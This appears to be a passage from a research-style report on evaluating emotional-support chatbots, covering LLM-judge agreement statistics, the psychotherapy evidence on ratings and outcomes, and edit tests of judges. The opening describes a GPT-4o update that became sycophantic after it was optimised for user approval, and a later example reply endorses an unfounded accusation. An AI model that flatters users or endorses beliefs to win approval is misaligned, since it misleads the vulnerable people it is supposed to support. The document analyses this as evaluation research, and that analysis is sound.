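The tests before launch then relied on much the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. These users seemed to like it. In the score-gain identity, a habit that raises approval without improving support adds to the evaluator error in both training and testing, so the test can't expose it. Usage is also a flawed measure of support, because people who come to depend on a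 chatbot will use it more.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of test questions, also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from the trained judgment of the expert testers who try out each new model. Some of them said this model's behavior felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to check specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

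In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, OpenAI said, the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how one reply felt at one moment, so it does not measure the reply's later effects.

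OpenAI's account is candid but contains no figures, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so readers can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI still considers that signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users can also recognise sycophancy, and people who rate single replies positively can still object to the model as a whole. The problem became clear to OpenAI within about two days of the full rollout, partly through user feedback. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

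### How well ratings predict what happens later

The choice between targets would hardly matter if ratings closely predicted later effects, because a team could collect whichever rating was cheapest. The best evidence on this comes from psychotherapy, where researchers have spent four decades comparing session ratings with how clients fare at the end of treatment.

Much of that work concerns the alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Squared, that means the alliance rating is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome across 59 samples. They repeated the analysis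 with 82 samples in *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (2018) and found a correlation of 0.28.

The breakdown by rater is most relevant to the choice of target. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two clients picked at random, the one with the higher rating also has the better outcome. If ratings and outcomes were unrelated, that chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes that both follow bell curves.

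| What was rated | Who rated it | Correlation with outcome | Higher-rated client does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Client | 0.25 | 58% |
| Alliance | Outside observer | 0.22 | 57% |
| Alliance | Therapist | 0.22 | 57% |
| Empathy | Client | 0.32 | 60% |
| Empathy | Outside observer | 0.25 | 58% |
| Empathy | Therapist | 0.20 | 56% |
| Empathic accuracy | Match between therapist's guesses and client's own account | 0.08 | 53% |

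The alliance figures come from Flückiger and colleagues, who adjusted them for overlap between results from the same study. The empathy figures come from the 2011 analysis. Clients' ratings have the highest figures in both sets, which is the best evidence for felt support as a target. The low figure for empathic accuracy, based on only five results, also suggests that guessing correctly what clients think matters less than whether they feel understood.

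But clients' ratings predict outcomes only slightly better than outside observers' ratings do, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either analysis. Some of it may also come from clients rating both the therapist's empathy and the outcome. A client who is pleased with therapy may rate both highly for that reason, and the empathy analysis counted client satisfaction among its outcomes. On this evidence, felt comfort and trained judgment both predict outcomes weakly and about equally well, so a team can't choose between them on that basis.

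The direction of cause is also uncertain, because clients who are getting better may come to like their therapist more. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation with outcomes of 0.30 for alliance ratings from the last few sessions but only 0.22 for those from the first five, when clients have had less time to improve. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), which pooled data on individual clients, found influence in both directions, with a better alliance both preceding and following relief from symptoms. An automated evaluator usually scores one reply or one short conversation, so the fairer comparison is the early figure, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

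Online, the emotional bond seems to be the part of the alliance that matters least. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) pooled 40 samples of people receiving psychological help over the internet and found an overall correlation of 0.21 between alliance and outcome. Agreement on the tasks of treatment correlated with outcome at 0.25, agreement on goals at 0.19, and the emotional bond at 0.12. This suggests that an evaluator that scores a supportive chatbot's warmth may be measuring the less useful part of a good relationship.

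Counting empathic moves is an even poorer way to predict whether therapy works. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, looked at how often therapists reflect back what the client has said or felt, regardless of how well they do it. Across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, the correlation with measures of effectiveness was at most 0.02. That may be a slight underestimate, because the analysis entered a zero whenever a study reported only that its result was not significant. Still, it is far below the 0.28 for the rated quality of empathy. An evaluator that has learned to spot reflections or stock empathic phrases could agree well with a checklist, yet its scores could be almost useless for predicting whether anyone gets better.

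### What a trial of a chatbot measures

A randomised trial can measure later effects directly. Researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or an alternative, then compare how the groups are doing afterwards. Chi and colleagues cite an early example by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), who tested Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy, on young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. After two weeks, the participants reported fewer symptoms of depression.

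That trial relied on users' reports about themselves, as measures of felt comfort do. But a person's report of how depressed they have been is less likely to be swayed by a reply's phrasing than their rating of the reply. Two weeks is long enough to see symptoms change but rather short for reliance to develop. A depression questionnaire would also miss the person who feels fine after dropping a friend who did nothing wrong, or who no longer decides anything alone. To cover later effects in full, a trial would need to measure distress, autonomy and reliance separately and continue for months.

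Woebot also followed a fixed therapeutic protocol, whereas current language models answer freely. A good result for one system is weak evidence about another, and a trial of a whole system can't show which of its replies helped. Automated evaluators are attractive partly because they can score each reply.

Chatbots make it much easier to randomly assign people to different styles of support. Elliott and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that researchers can't ethically assign clients to therapists known to lack empathy, which is why the psychotherapy evidence is mostly correlational. A chatbot developer could randomly assign users to two acceptable styles, such as the friend and therapist personas, while keeping the underlying model the same. If the friend persona's users were more distressed or more entrenched in their grievances a month later than the therapist persona's users, that would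 be evidence that endorsement does harm. If they were doing better, the trained raters' worries about endorsement would seem exaggerated.

### The ceiling on an evaluator that imitates ratings

Most learned evaluators imitate ratings of some kind. If one matched a human rater's scores exactly, its scores would correlate with later effects as well as the rater's do, at about 0.28 if the psychotherapy figures carry over. If a real evaluator's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.8, and its errors are unrelated to outcomes, its correlation with outcomes drops to 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22. That accounts for 5% of the variation in outcomes. Given two clients, the one whose conversation scored higher would have the better outcome 57% of the time.

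Adding more ratings of a similar kind doesn't improve the prediction of outcomes much. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* found that alliance and perceived empathy correlate with each other at 0.50, so they partly measure the same thing. If each correlates with outcome at 0.28, together they account for about 10% of the variation in outcome, less than the 16% obtained by adding their separate shares.

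Evaluators could exceed this ceiling. One person's ratings are noisy, but an evaluator trained on many raters can learn what their ratings have in common and ignore the rest. If half the variation in single ratings were noise, an evaluator that captured only the other half could reach a correlation of about 0.40. The psychotherapy figures may also be low because most therapists in a study are fairly competent, which leaves less variation to relate to outcomes. Chatbots could differ more. An evaluator trained directly on later effects would not be subject to this limit, if enough outcome data were available to train it.

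The 8% figure understates how useful ratings can be for comparing whole systems. Most of what determines one person's outcome has nothing to do with the conversation, and averaging over thousands of users removes much of that noise, so a weak correlation across individuals can accompany a reliable difference between systems. Suppose a new system's ratings are half a standard deviation higher than the old one's, which would be a large gain. If the ratings reflect something that causes better outcomes, and does so equally for both systems, users' outcomes should improve by 0.5 × 0.28, or 0.14 standard deviations. That benefit is small per person but worthwhile across millions of people. A trial would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

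Ratings might predict which of a system's users will do well without predicting which system helps its users more. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found this pattern among human therapists who treated young people for mental health problems and addiction. Among clients of the same therapist, those who rated the alliance more highly tended to have better outcomes. But therapists with higher average ratings did not get better results than their colleagues. A single null result can't show that such differences between therapists never matter. But if chatbots follow the same pattern, a system could get higher average ratings than its rivals without helping its users more.

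## Agreement with human ratings: how it is measured and what it shows

Whichever target a team chooses, it usually has people rate a set of replies, scores the same replies with the evaluator, and reports how well the two agree. The result depends heavily on which statistic the team picks, which replies it includes, and whether it compares single replies or averages over whole systems. For example, an evaluator that can't tell good replies from bad can reach 82% agreement, and one that is typically off by a full point on a single reply can still rank systems well.

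### Four measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of replies to which the judge and the human give the same rating. It is easy to understand but misleading when nearly every reply gets the same mark. Suppose a judge and a human each give top marks to 90 of 100 replies, and they coincide on 81 of those:

| | Human: top marks | Human: lower marks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: top marks | 81 | 9 |
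| Judge: lower marks | 9 | 1 |

The human and the automated judge each gave the top mark to 90 of the 100 replies, and they agree on 82. A judge that assigned its 90 top marks at random would also agree with the human on 82 replies on average: 81 top marks (100 × 0.9 × 0.9) and one lower mark (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). The agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge can find the replies the human disliked.

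Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the two raters would reach if each assigned marks at random but used each mark as often as before. In the example, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0. If the two had shared five of their ten lower marks, exact agreement would be 90% and kappa 0.44. With this many top marks, exact agreement always lies between 80% and 100%, however bad the judge is.

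Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. The consistency version ignores any constant difference in leniency between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error:

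consistency = variance between replies / (variance between replies + random error)

absolute agreement = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + random error)

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, looks only at order. It replaces each rating with its rank and correlates the ranks.

These measures can disagree completely. If a human rates four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, the results are:

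| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 |

Which measure of agreement matters depends on how the scores are used. A constant leniency cancels in the score-gain identity, so this judge would be perfect for comparing systems. But it would be dangerous for a team that releases any chatbot scoring at least 4 for safety, because the leniency could lift an unsafe chatbot above that threshold.

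### Agreement at the top of the scale

The problem in the worked example also occurs with real data. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots remember and use what a person told them in earlier sessions. GPT-4o plays the person, then rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 on memory, personalization and emotional support. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 30 dialogue examples, for two versions of the open model Mistral-24B. One had the person's whole history in its prompt, and the other retrieved the most relevant earlier sessions.

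| Version | Exact agreement | Average difference | Weighted kappa | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval | 86.7% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The version with better exact agreement has a much lower kappa. Chen and colleagues explain that the human ratings were heavily skewed towards the maximum, and argue that exact agreement and the average difference are better guides in this case.

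Their explanation of the low kappa is convincing. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o gave the retrieval version an average of 4.90 on each of the three criteria, so at least nine in ten of its ratings were 5s, much as in the worked example. But a program that gave every dialogue a 5 would probably have matched the human ratings about as often, so the 86.7% agreement isn't evidence that GPT-4o is a good judge. The sample had too few poor dialogues to show whether GPT-4o can recognise one, and the researchers would have had to include some on purpose to find out. On factual questions, where GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare against, its kappa was about 0.7 for both versions.

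### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

The best evidence in favor of LLM judges comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one person shares a problem and another offers support. Each dataset has its own framework for rating empathy, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. One framework is the scheme that Sharma and colleagues developed for online forums.

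Three communication experts, all co-authors, independently rated every conversation. Crowdworkers had rated the same conversations, mostly when the datasets were first built. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main LLM judge. Its prompt included an explanation of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores.

The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. Between Gemini and the experts it was 0.60, and between the crowd and the experts only 0.33. The medians hide large differences between questions:

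| What the raters judged | Two experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Staying relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

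Gemini did best at rating behavior that is easy to point to in the text, such as questions and advice, and worst at rating the dismissal of emotions, which is probably the most harmful behavior in the table. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which would lower kappa as in the worked example, but the experts reached a kappa of 0.49 on the same conversations.

Comparing 0.60 with 0.58 also makes the model look slightly better than it is. The 0.58 measures agreement between one expert and another, while the 0.60 measures Gemini's agreement with the median of all three experts, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a fourth expert as good as the others should reach roughly 0.68 against the average of the three. So Gemini probably falls a little short of a typical expert, though it is still far closer to the experts than the crowd is. Adding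 more crowdworkers doesn't seem to close the gap, because even the average crowd rating agreed less well with the experts than the experts did with each other.

Kumar and colleagues also show how much a less suitable statistic can distort such results. Many papers treat the expert rating as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Researchers often split a 7-point scale into "low" and "high" to calculate it. When one expert's ratings of whether a reply makes someone feel accepted were compared with the crowd's, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where the scale was split, so a team could report very different scores from the same ratings.

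### Whose ratings to match

Crowdworkers were more generous than experts, giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues found that in 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive in one dataset, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. One reply told the person that everybody wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treated an individual's trouble as something that happens to everyone, while one crowdworker saw it as validation. Lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues similarly missed much of the endorsement that experts found.

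One dataset also contains ratings from the people who had shared their problems. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, the crowd agreed with them better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If an automated evaluator is meant to measure how comforted people feel, experts may be the wrong people to compare it with.

Kumar and colleagues warn that support seekers and crowdworkers might simply both be generous raters. Weighted kappa falls when ratings differ in level, so it would favour crowdworkers over stricter experts. A rank correlation would show whether crowdworkers are also better than experts at identifying which replies support seekers preferred.

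### Choosing between two replies

Asking raters to choose the better of two replies removes differences in how lenient they are. *HEART* (2026) uses this format to compare people and language models as supporters. Both people and models wrote the next message for 300 conversation histories, most of them from the support chats that Liu and colleagues collected. Five human raters per pair then chose between two messages without a rubric. LLM judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose between the same pairs with a rubric.

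Across 1,125 comparisons, the judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). Assuming 50% agreement by chance, 78.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57, close to the figures Kumar and colleagues got with a quite different method. Agreement fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs, where neither the human raters nor the judges' detailed scores showed a clear winner.

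Disagreement about near-ties is mostly harmless if it is random. In *HEART* it wasn't. When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to prefer warm messages that could have fitted almost any conversation. A system that writes many such messages would gain from those errors in every comparison. (Some of the authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the ranking, although that doesn't obviously affect the agreement figures.)

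*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) compares whole conversations. Its rubric follows the psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping, in which the supporter first explores the problem, then helps the person gain insight, and finally helps them act. GPT-4o played 25 people seeking help, each of whom talked to six support agents, made from three language models with and without instructions based on Hill's model. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, compared two conversations at a time on nine skills. It judged every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the pair counted as a tie.

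Two PhD-level annotators rated 100 of the pairs. The abstract reports that the judge matched them on 83% to 86% of decisions, depending on the stage, and describes this as human-level reliability. Each percentage is based on only 27 to 29 decisions, after the researchers combined the ratings across conversations and dropped ties. In the exploration stage, the judge matched the annotators on 24 of 28 decisions, which gives a 95% interval from about 69% to 94%.

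The uncombined decisions are more informative:

| Stage | Combined | Number | Uncombined | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 86% | 28 | 88% | 230 |
| Insight | 83% | 29 | 73% | 242 |
| Action | 85% | 27 | 74% | 322 |

Among the nine skills, agreement ranged from 91% for empathic understanding to 58% for noticing whether the person is ready for a new insight. The 58% comes from 71 decisions, so it could easily be chance. To rate this skill, a judge has to notice hesitation or confusion and credit the supporter for holding back, which is less visible in the text than an empathic sentence.

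The comparison was also fairly easy in one respect, because nine of the 15 possible pairings matched an agent given Hill's instructions with one that lacked them, and the instructed agents consistently won. An evaluator that detects such a deliberate difference might not detect the smaller difference between successive versions of the same system.

### Some qualities are harder to judge than others

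MentalAlign-70k, a benchmark by Badawi and colleagues, allows a much larger comparison of this kind. It contains 1,000 messages, each with ten replies, one from the original human responder and one from each of nine language models. The experts and the four LLM judges rated the replies on seven qualities. For each quality, the researchers computed both versions of the intraclass correlation from the average score of each source of replies. They left out the judge's own model or a closely related one, so each correlation rests on nine averages.

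They also published the average squared error, which must describe single replies, judging by its size. Its square root gives a typical error in points. The ranges below cover the four judges.

| Quality | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement | Typical error on one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 1.1–1.2 |
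| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 0.7 |

On empathy, the judges rank the sources much as the experts do, so consistency is high, but they score nearly every source too high, so absolute agreement is poor. Badawi and colleagues suggest correcting such constant errors by calibration, which means subtracting the average inflation. They consider this more promising for guidance and informativeness than for empathy, because the empathy figures are very uncertain. For example, GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84 for empathy has a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

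Safety has the worst correlations and the smallest errors because most replies were safe. The experts gave each of the nine models an average safety rating between 4.46 and 4.96. That leaves little variation for a judge to match, and a judge can stay close to the experts' ratings by giving nearly every reply a 5.

The automated judges seem to have missed most of the experts' concerns about safety. One judge, o4-mini, gave an average safety score of 4.97, so it can have marked down at most one reply in 30. The experts' average for the same replies was 4.72, which means they took off more than eight times as many points in total. The low correlation for safety is therefore probably not just a statistical effect of most replies being safe.

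### Good rankings from poor single scores

When rating guidance, o4-mini had a typical error of 1.06 points on a 5-point scale for a single reply, even though its consistency with the experts was 0.95, which most readers would take to mean near-perfect agreement. Subtracting its constant leniency of 0.44 points would only reduce the error to 0.96.

Both figures can be right because averaging reduces random error. If the errors on single replies are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.96 points, the error in an average over 1,000 replies has a standard deviation of 0.96/√1000, or about 0.03 points. The nine models' averages for guidance range from 3.07 to 4.51, so an error of 0.03 hardly affects their order.

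Now take two systems whose replies truly differ by 0.3 points. On one reply from each, the judge's errors combine to a standard deviation of about 1.36, and it will score the better reply higher only 59% of the time. On averages over 1,000 replies, it will rank the better system first practically every time. (This assumes bell-shaped errors, and blames the judge for the whole gap when some of it must be noise in the human ratings.)

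System-level agreement measures how well an evaluator and human raters agree on the averages or rankings of whole systems, so it is the right evidence for a table that ranks systems. Best-of-n selection and training need item-level agreement, which is agreement on single replies, because both rely on scores for individual replies. An evaluator with excellent system-level agreement could still be a poor tool for selection or training.

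Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a judge's bias toward one system's style. A high correlation over nine sources shows that this bias was small compared with the differences between those nine. It does not show that the bias would be small for a tenth system, which may have a style the judge has not scored before.

With only nine averages, one unusual source can also dominate the correlation. Badawi and colleagues report the experts' averages for the nine models separately from those for the nine sources that each judge scored, so the rating of the original human replies can be worked out. For guidance, it was about 2.1, while the lowest-rated model got 3.07. In the set scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaving out the human replies would cut the variance between the experts' averages by about 60%. Part of the high correlation for guidance therefore probably comes from how easy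 it is to see that the human replies offered much less guidance than any model's. Developers mostly want a judge to tell models apart, which is harder.

The same caution applies to TheraJudge, a small open evaluator trained on the human ratings from this project. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) reports intraclass correlations with clinicians of 0.87 to 0.95, including on safety and relevance, where the general-purpose judges had done badly. That would be an advance, and the researchers took care to keep similar messages from appearing in both the training and test sets. But they take the statistic from the earlier study and compare TheraJudge with the results published there. If they also computed it over averages, 0.95 means that TheraJudge ranks sources of replies well, not that its score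 for a particular reply is reliable. The system they built around it nevertheless uses those scores to decide which replies to revise and how.

### Judges that agree with each other

An evaluator can be highly repeatable without agreeing with experts. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model play people in distress talking to three chatbots, mostly in situations that test a chatbot's safety. Two automated judges from different companies then scored 57 conversations in Mexican Spanish from 1 to 10. Their scores differed by at most one point 93% of the time and correlated at 0.84, and both judges ranked the chatbots in the same order.

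The same conversations got different results when one of these judges used a stricter rubric. Instead of choosing a number from 1 to 10, it answered five yes-or-no questions for each quality, and its score was the share of passes multiplied by ten. The average fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and scores dropped by at least a point on 10 of the 19 qualities. For avoiding unwelcome reminders of past trauma, the average fell from 7.3 to 3.3. The ranking changed too:

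| Chatbot | Standard rubric | Strict rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 |

Chacón Sartori calls the difference "score inflation." The evidence for inflation is weaker here than in MentalAlign-70k, where human experts provided the reference scores. In this case, the reference scores come from the same model with a stricter rubric, so they could be the inaccurate ones. But the two sets of scores can't both be accurate measures of the same thing, and the close agreement between the two judges didn't reveal the problem.

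The judges in *HEART* also agreed with one another more often than with people (85.9% of the time on average, compared with 78.7%). Models from different companies evidently share some preferences that human raters don't. A panel of three such judges will produce steadier scores than a single judge, but averaging won't remove the preferences they share.

### When the human raters disagree

Chacón Sartori also ran a small pilot with two licensed psychologists. They chose one conversation from each pair without knowing which chatbot had produced which. An LLM judge, different from the two above, also chose. The judge agreed with one psychologist on 76% of 21 choices and with the other on 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other on 47% of 17 choices.

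Chacón Sartori points out that the judge agreed with each psychologist at least as well as they agreed with each other, which is a common standard for validating LLM judges. The standard makes sense when experts largely agree. When they agree only 47% of the time, a coin flip would be expected to meet it, because it would match each of them on half the choices. The 76% agreement is some evidence that the judge's choices reflect one psychologist's preferences, but the pilot can't show that the judge picks out better support, since the two experts showed no common view of what better support is.

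Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can agree with them. When two people choose differently, a judge can match only one of them. If they agree on a share *a* of the choices, the judge's average agreement with the two can't exceed (1 + a)/2. That limit is about 90% for the 79.5% agreement in *HEART*, and it would be 73.5% for 47% agreement. Ratings have a similar limit. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.58, a judge that perfectly captured what their ratings have in common would correlate with either expert's at √0.58, or 0.76. At 0.29, the figure for communicating an understanding of someone's feelings, the limit is 0.54. Newer LLM judges than those in these studies may well agree better with people, but the same limits apply to them.

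The average rating of three experts who correlate with each other at 0.58 is a much steadier reference than a single expert's rating, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at about 0.90. Averaging works if the experts disagree because each is a little inconsistent or idiosyncratic, but less well if they hold different views of good support, as experts and crowdworkers seem to. For example, if one rater values warmth and another values challenge, their average may favor a reply that neither wants.

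Low agreement sometimes comes from the question being asked. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed least on the framework that treats empathy as a single quality, and suggest that researchers use such results to improve their questions. Before their main study, Madani and Srihari ran a trial with 50 pairs of conversations and rewrote or dropped every item on which annotators' kappa was below 0.5. This makes the measurement more reliable, but a quality that people struggle to agree on may still matter a great deal to the person seeking support, and it no longer affects the score once its item is dropped.

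### What an agreement figure supports

Agreement between an evaluator and human raters supports conclusions about similar replies and similar raters. Kumar and colleagues used 200 conversations, all with human supporters. Their results are good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can rate the empathy in messages from crowdworkers and forum users about as experts would. But teams mostly want to score replies from language models, which are more fluent and more uniform, and the evidence for those replies is only indirect. *Echo-N1*'s reward model agreed with people much less often when a different model wrote the replies, so the source of the replies can matter a lot. Training a system on an evaluator's scores also changes the system's replies, so agreement measured before training may not hold afterward.

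The other studies have similar limits. Messages in *HEART* are one to three sentences long, so its 78.7% doesn't show whether a judge can assess a whole conversation. Madani and Srihari use whole conversations, but with simulated people, who may respond to a clumsy question more patiently than a real person in distress would.

Even when agreement is measured on exactly the right kind of replies, it can miss the error that matters most for a score gain. Suppose a judge's ratings have a weighted kappa of 0.60 with human ratings, both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and half of the replies come from an old system and half from a new one. If the judge then overrates every reply from the new system by a further 0.3 points, kappa falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, but the published gain grows by 0.3. A pooled kappa therefore can't rule out a false gain of 0.3 points, which is large compared with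 the 0.43-point improvement that human raters found in the revised replies Rahman and colleagues produced with TheraJudge's help. Calculating the average error separately for each system, as CCN's developers could have done, would reveal the problem.

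## Length, warmth and stock phrases: separating surface change from better dialogue

Measuring the error for each system requires human ratings, and human raters may favor long, warm replies as much as the evaluator does. It therefore helps to test the evaluator directly by changing one thing about a reply and checking the effect on the score. If adding filler raises the score, a system that pads its replies will score higher without improving. A system can also get worse without its score falling if the evaluator doesn't penalize a harmful change. In the score-gain identity, evaluator error then rises by the amount of quality lost.

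### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues designed the paired test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* to measure these two mistakes. It scores a judge on invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it.

Invariance and sensitivity are measured on different sets of edits, so a good score on one doesn't limit the score on the other. A program that rates every reply 4 out of 5 has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, and a program that changes its rating after any edit has the reverse. Both could be written without any analysis of what the reply means. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because both of these useless programs would get 0.5.

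A judge that gives grades can also score higher on invariance and lower on sensitivity, or the reverse, depending on how large a grade change counts as a changed verdict. If the grade must move by two points, almost any judge will appear invariant and few will appear sensitive. Chen and colleagues therefore collected a grade from every judge, chose a cut-off for each that kept invariance at 0.90 or above, and compared sensitivity at those cut-offs.

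The study used scientific claims and tested whether judges could tell when a claim went further than its evidence. Three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the test included only edits whose intended effect most of them confirmed. The seven judges differed widely in sensitivity, which averaged 0.319, compared with 0.945 for invariance. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most responsive, changed its verdict after 56% of the meaningful edits, while Llama 4 Scout, the least responsive, did so after 9%.

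The judges responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but to only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". That is worrying for supportive dialogue, where a reply often goes wrong by stating a guess about someone's motives as fact. The percentages may differ for emotional support, but a team could run the same test there.

### Three edits to one supportive reply

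Take the missed birthday dinner again, and suppose the person had helped their friend, Maya, to plan it. Here is a decent reply with three edited versions:

| Version | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Missing Maya's birthday dinner must hurt, especially after you helped her plan it. It makes sense that you feel humiliated. Have you been able to ask her about it? | 29 |
| Padded | Thank you for your message. I have read what you wrote, and I would like to reply to it. [The original reply.] That is what I wanted to say for now. | 57 |
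| Stripped of detail | Missing something like this must hurt, especially after you had tried so hard. It makes sense that you feel upset. Have you been able to talk about it yet? | 29 |
| Endorsing a belief | Missing Maya's birthday dinner must hurt, especially after you helped her plan it. She clearly did this to humiliate you. Have you been able to ask her about it? | 29 |

The padding nearly doubles the length without adding any support, so the score shouldn't rise, though it could reasonably fall a little if the rubric covers natural style. The stripped version is just as warm and long, but it could be sent to almost anyone who has been disappointed, so an evaluator scoring understanding should mark it down. The last version replaces a statement about the person's feelings with one about Maya's intentions, which the chatbot can't know.

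Whether the last edit should raise or lower the score depends on whether the score is meant to reflect trained judgment or felt comfort. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own categories when they note that changing a sentence's tone is harmless if the criterion is accuracy but not if it is tone.

A team would make these edits to perhaps a hundred replies, then count how often the score stays the same after padding and how often it falls after the other two edits. A judge that raises the score for a stripped reply is reacting to the edit, but in the wrong direction. The judges in *HEART* preferred generic warm messages, which is a reason to expect scoring errors on stripped replies.

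Lengthening a sentence without changing its meaning is surprisingly hard. Chen and colleagues had a model try, and it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Annotators judged by majority vote that 67% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences had changed in meaning. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about the two kinds of lengthening edit, so Chen and colleagues dropped both. The 0.945 therefore measures steadiness under changes of formatting, register and word order, but not length.

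Supportive dialogue has the same problem. "Many people would feel this way" tells the person that their reaction is normal, which may be just what they needed to hear, even though the sentence looks like filler. People should check padded replies for sentences like this before anyone uses the replies to test a judge.

### What a model can guess from the surface

Low sensitivity can go unnoticed if the labels used to check judges are easy to guess from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which of two replies was labeled as better, using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public collections of paired replies, the predictors were right between 55% and 67% of the time, where chance is 50%.

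The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, where the labels are votes by human raters. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people voted for length and formatting or the better answers also happened to be longer and tidier. In either case, agreeing with those votes two thirds of the time doesn't show that a judge understands the answers. The 78.7% agreement in *HEART* is well above that, but running a surface-only predictor on the same pairs of messages would show how much of the agreement requires reading them.

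Controlling length when building a test set can also backfire. RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models, includes only pairs in which the preferred reply is no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter reply then gave the right answer for 59.7% of pairs. The same method came closest to chance on RM-Bench, at 54.7%. RM-Bench includes each pair in three levels of style so that neither a plain nor an elaborate style can reveal the right answer.

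### Length bias in judges and in people

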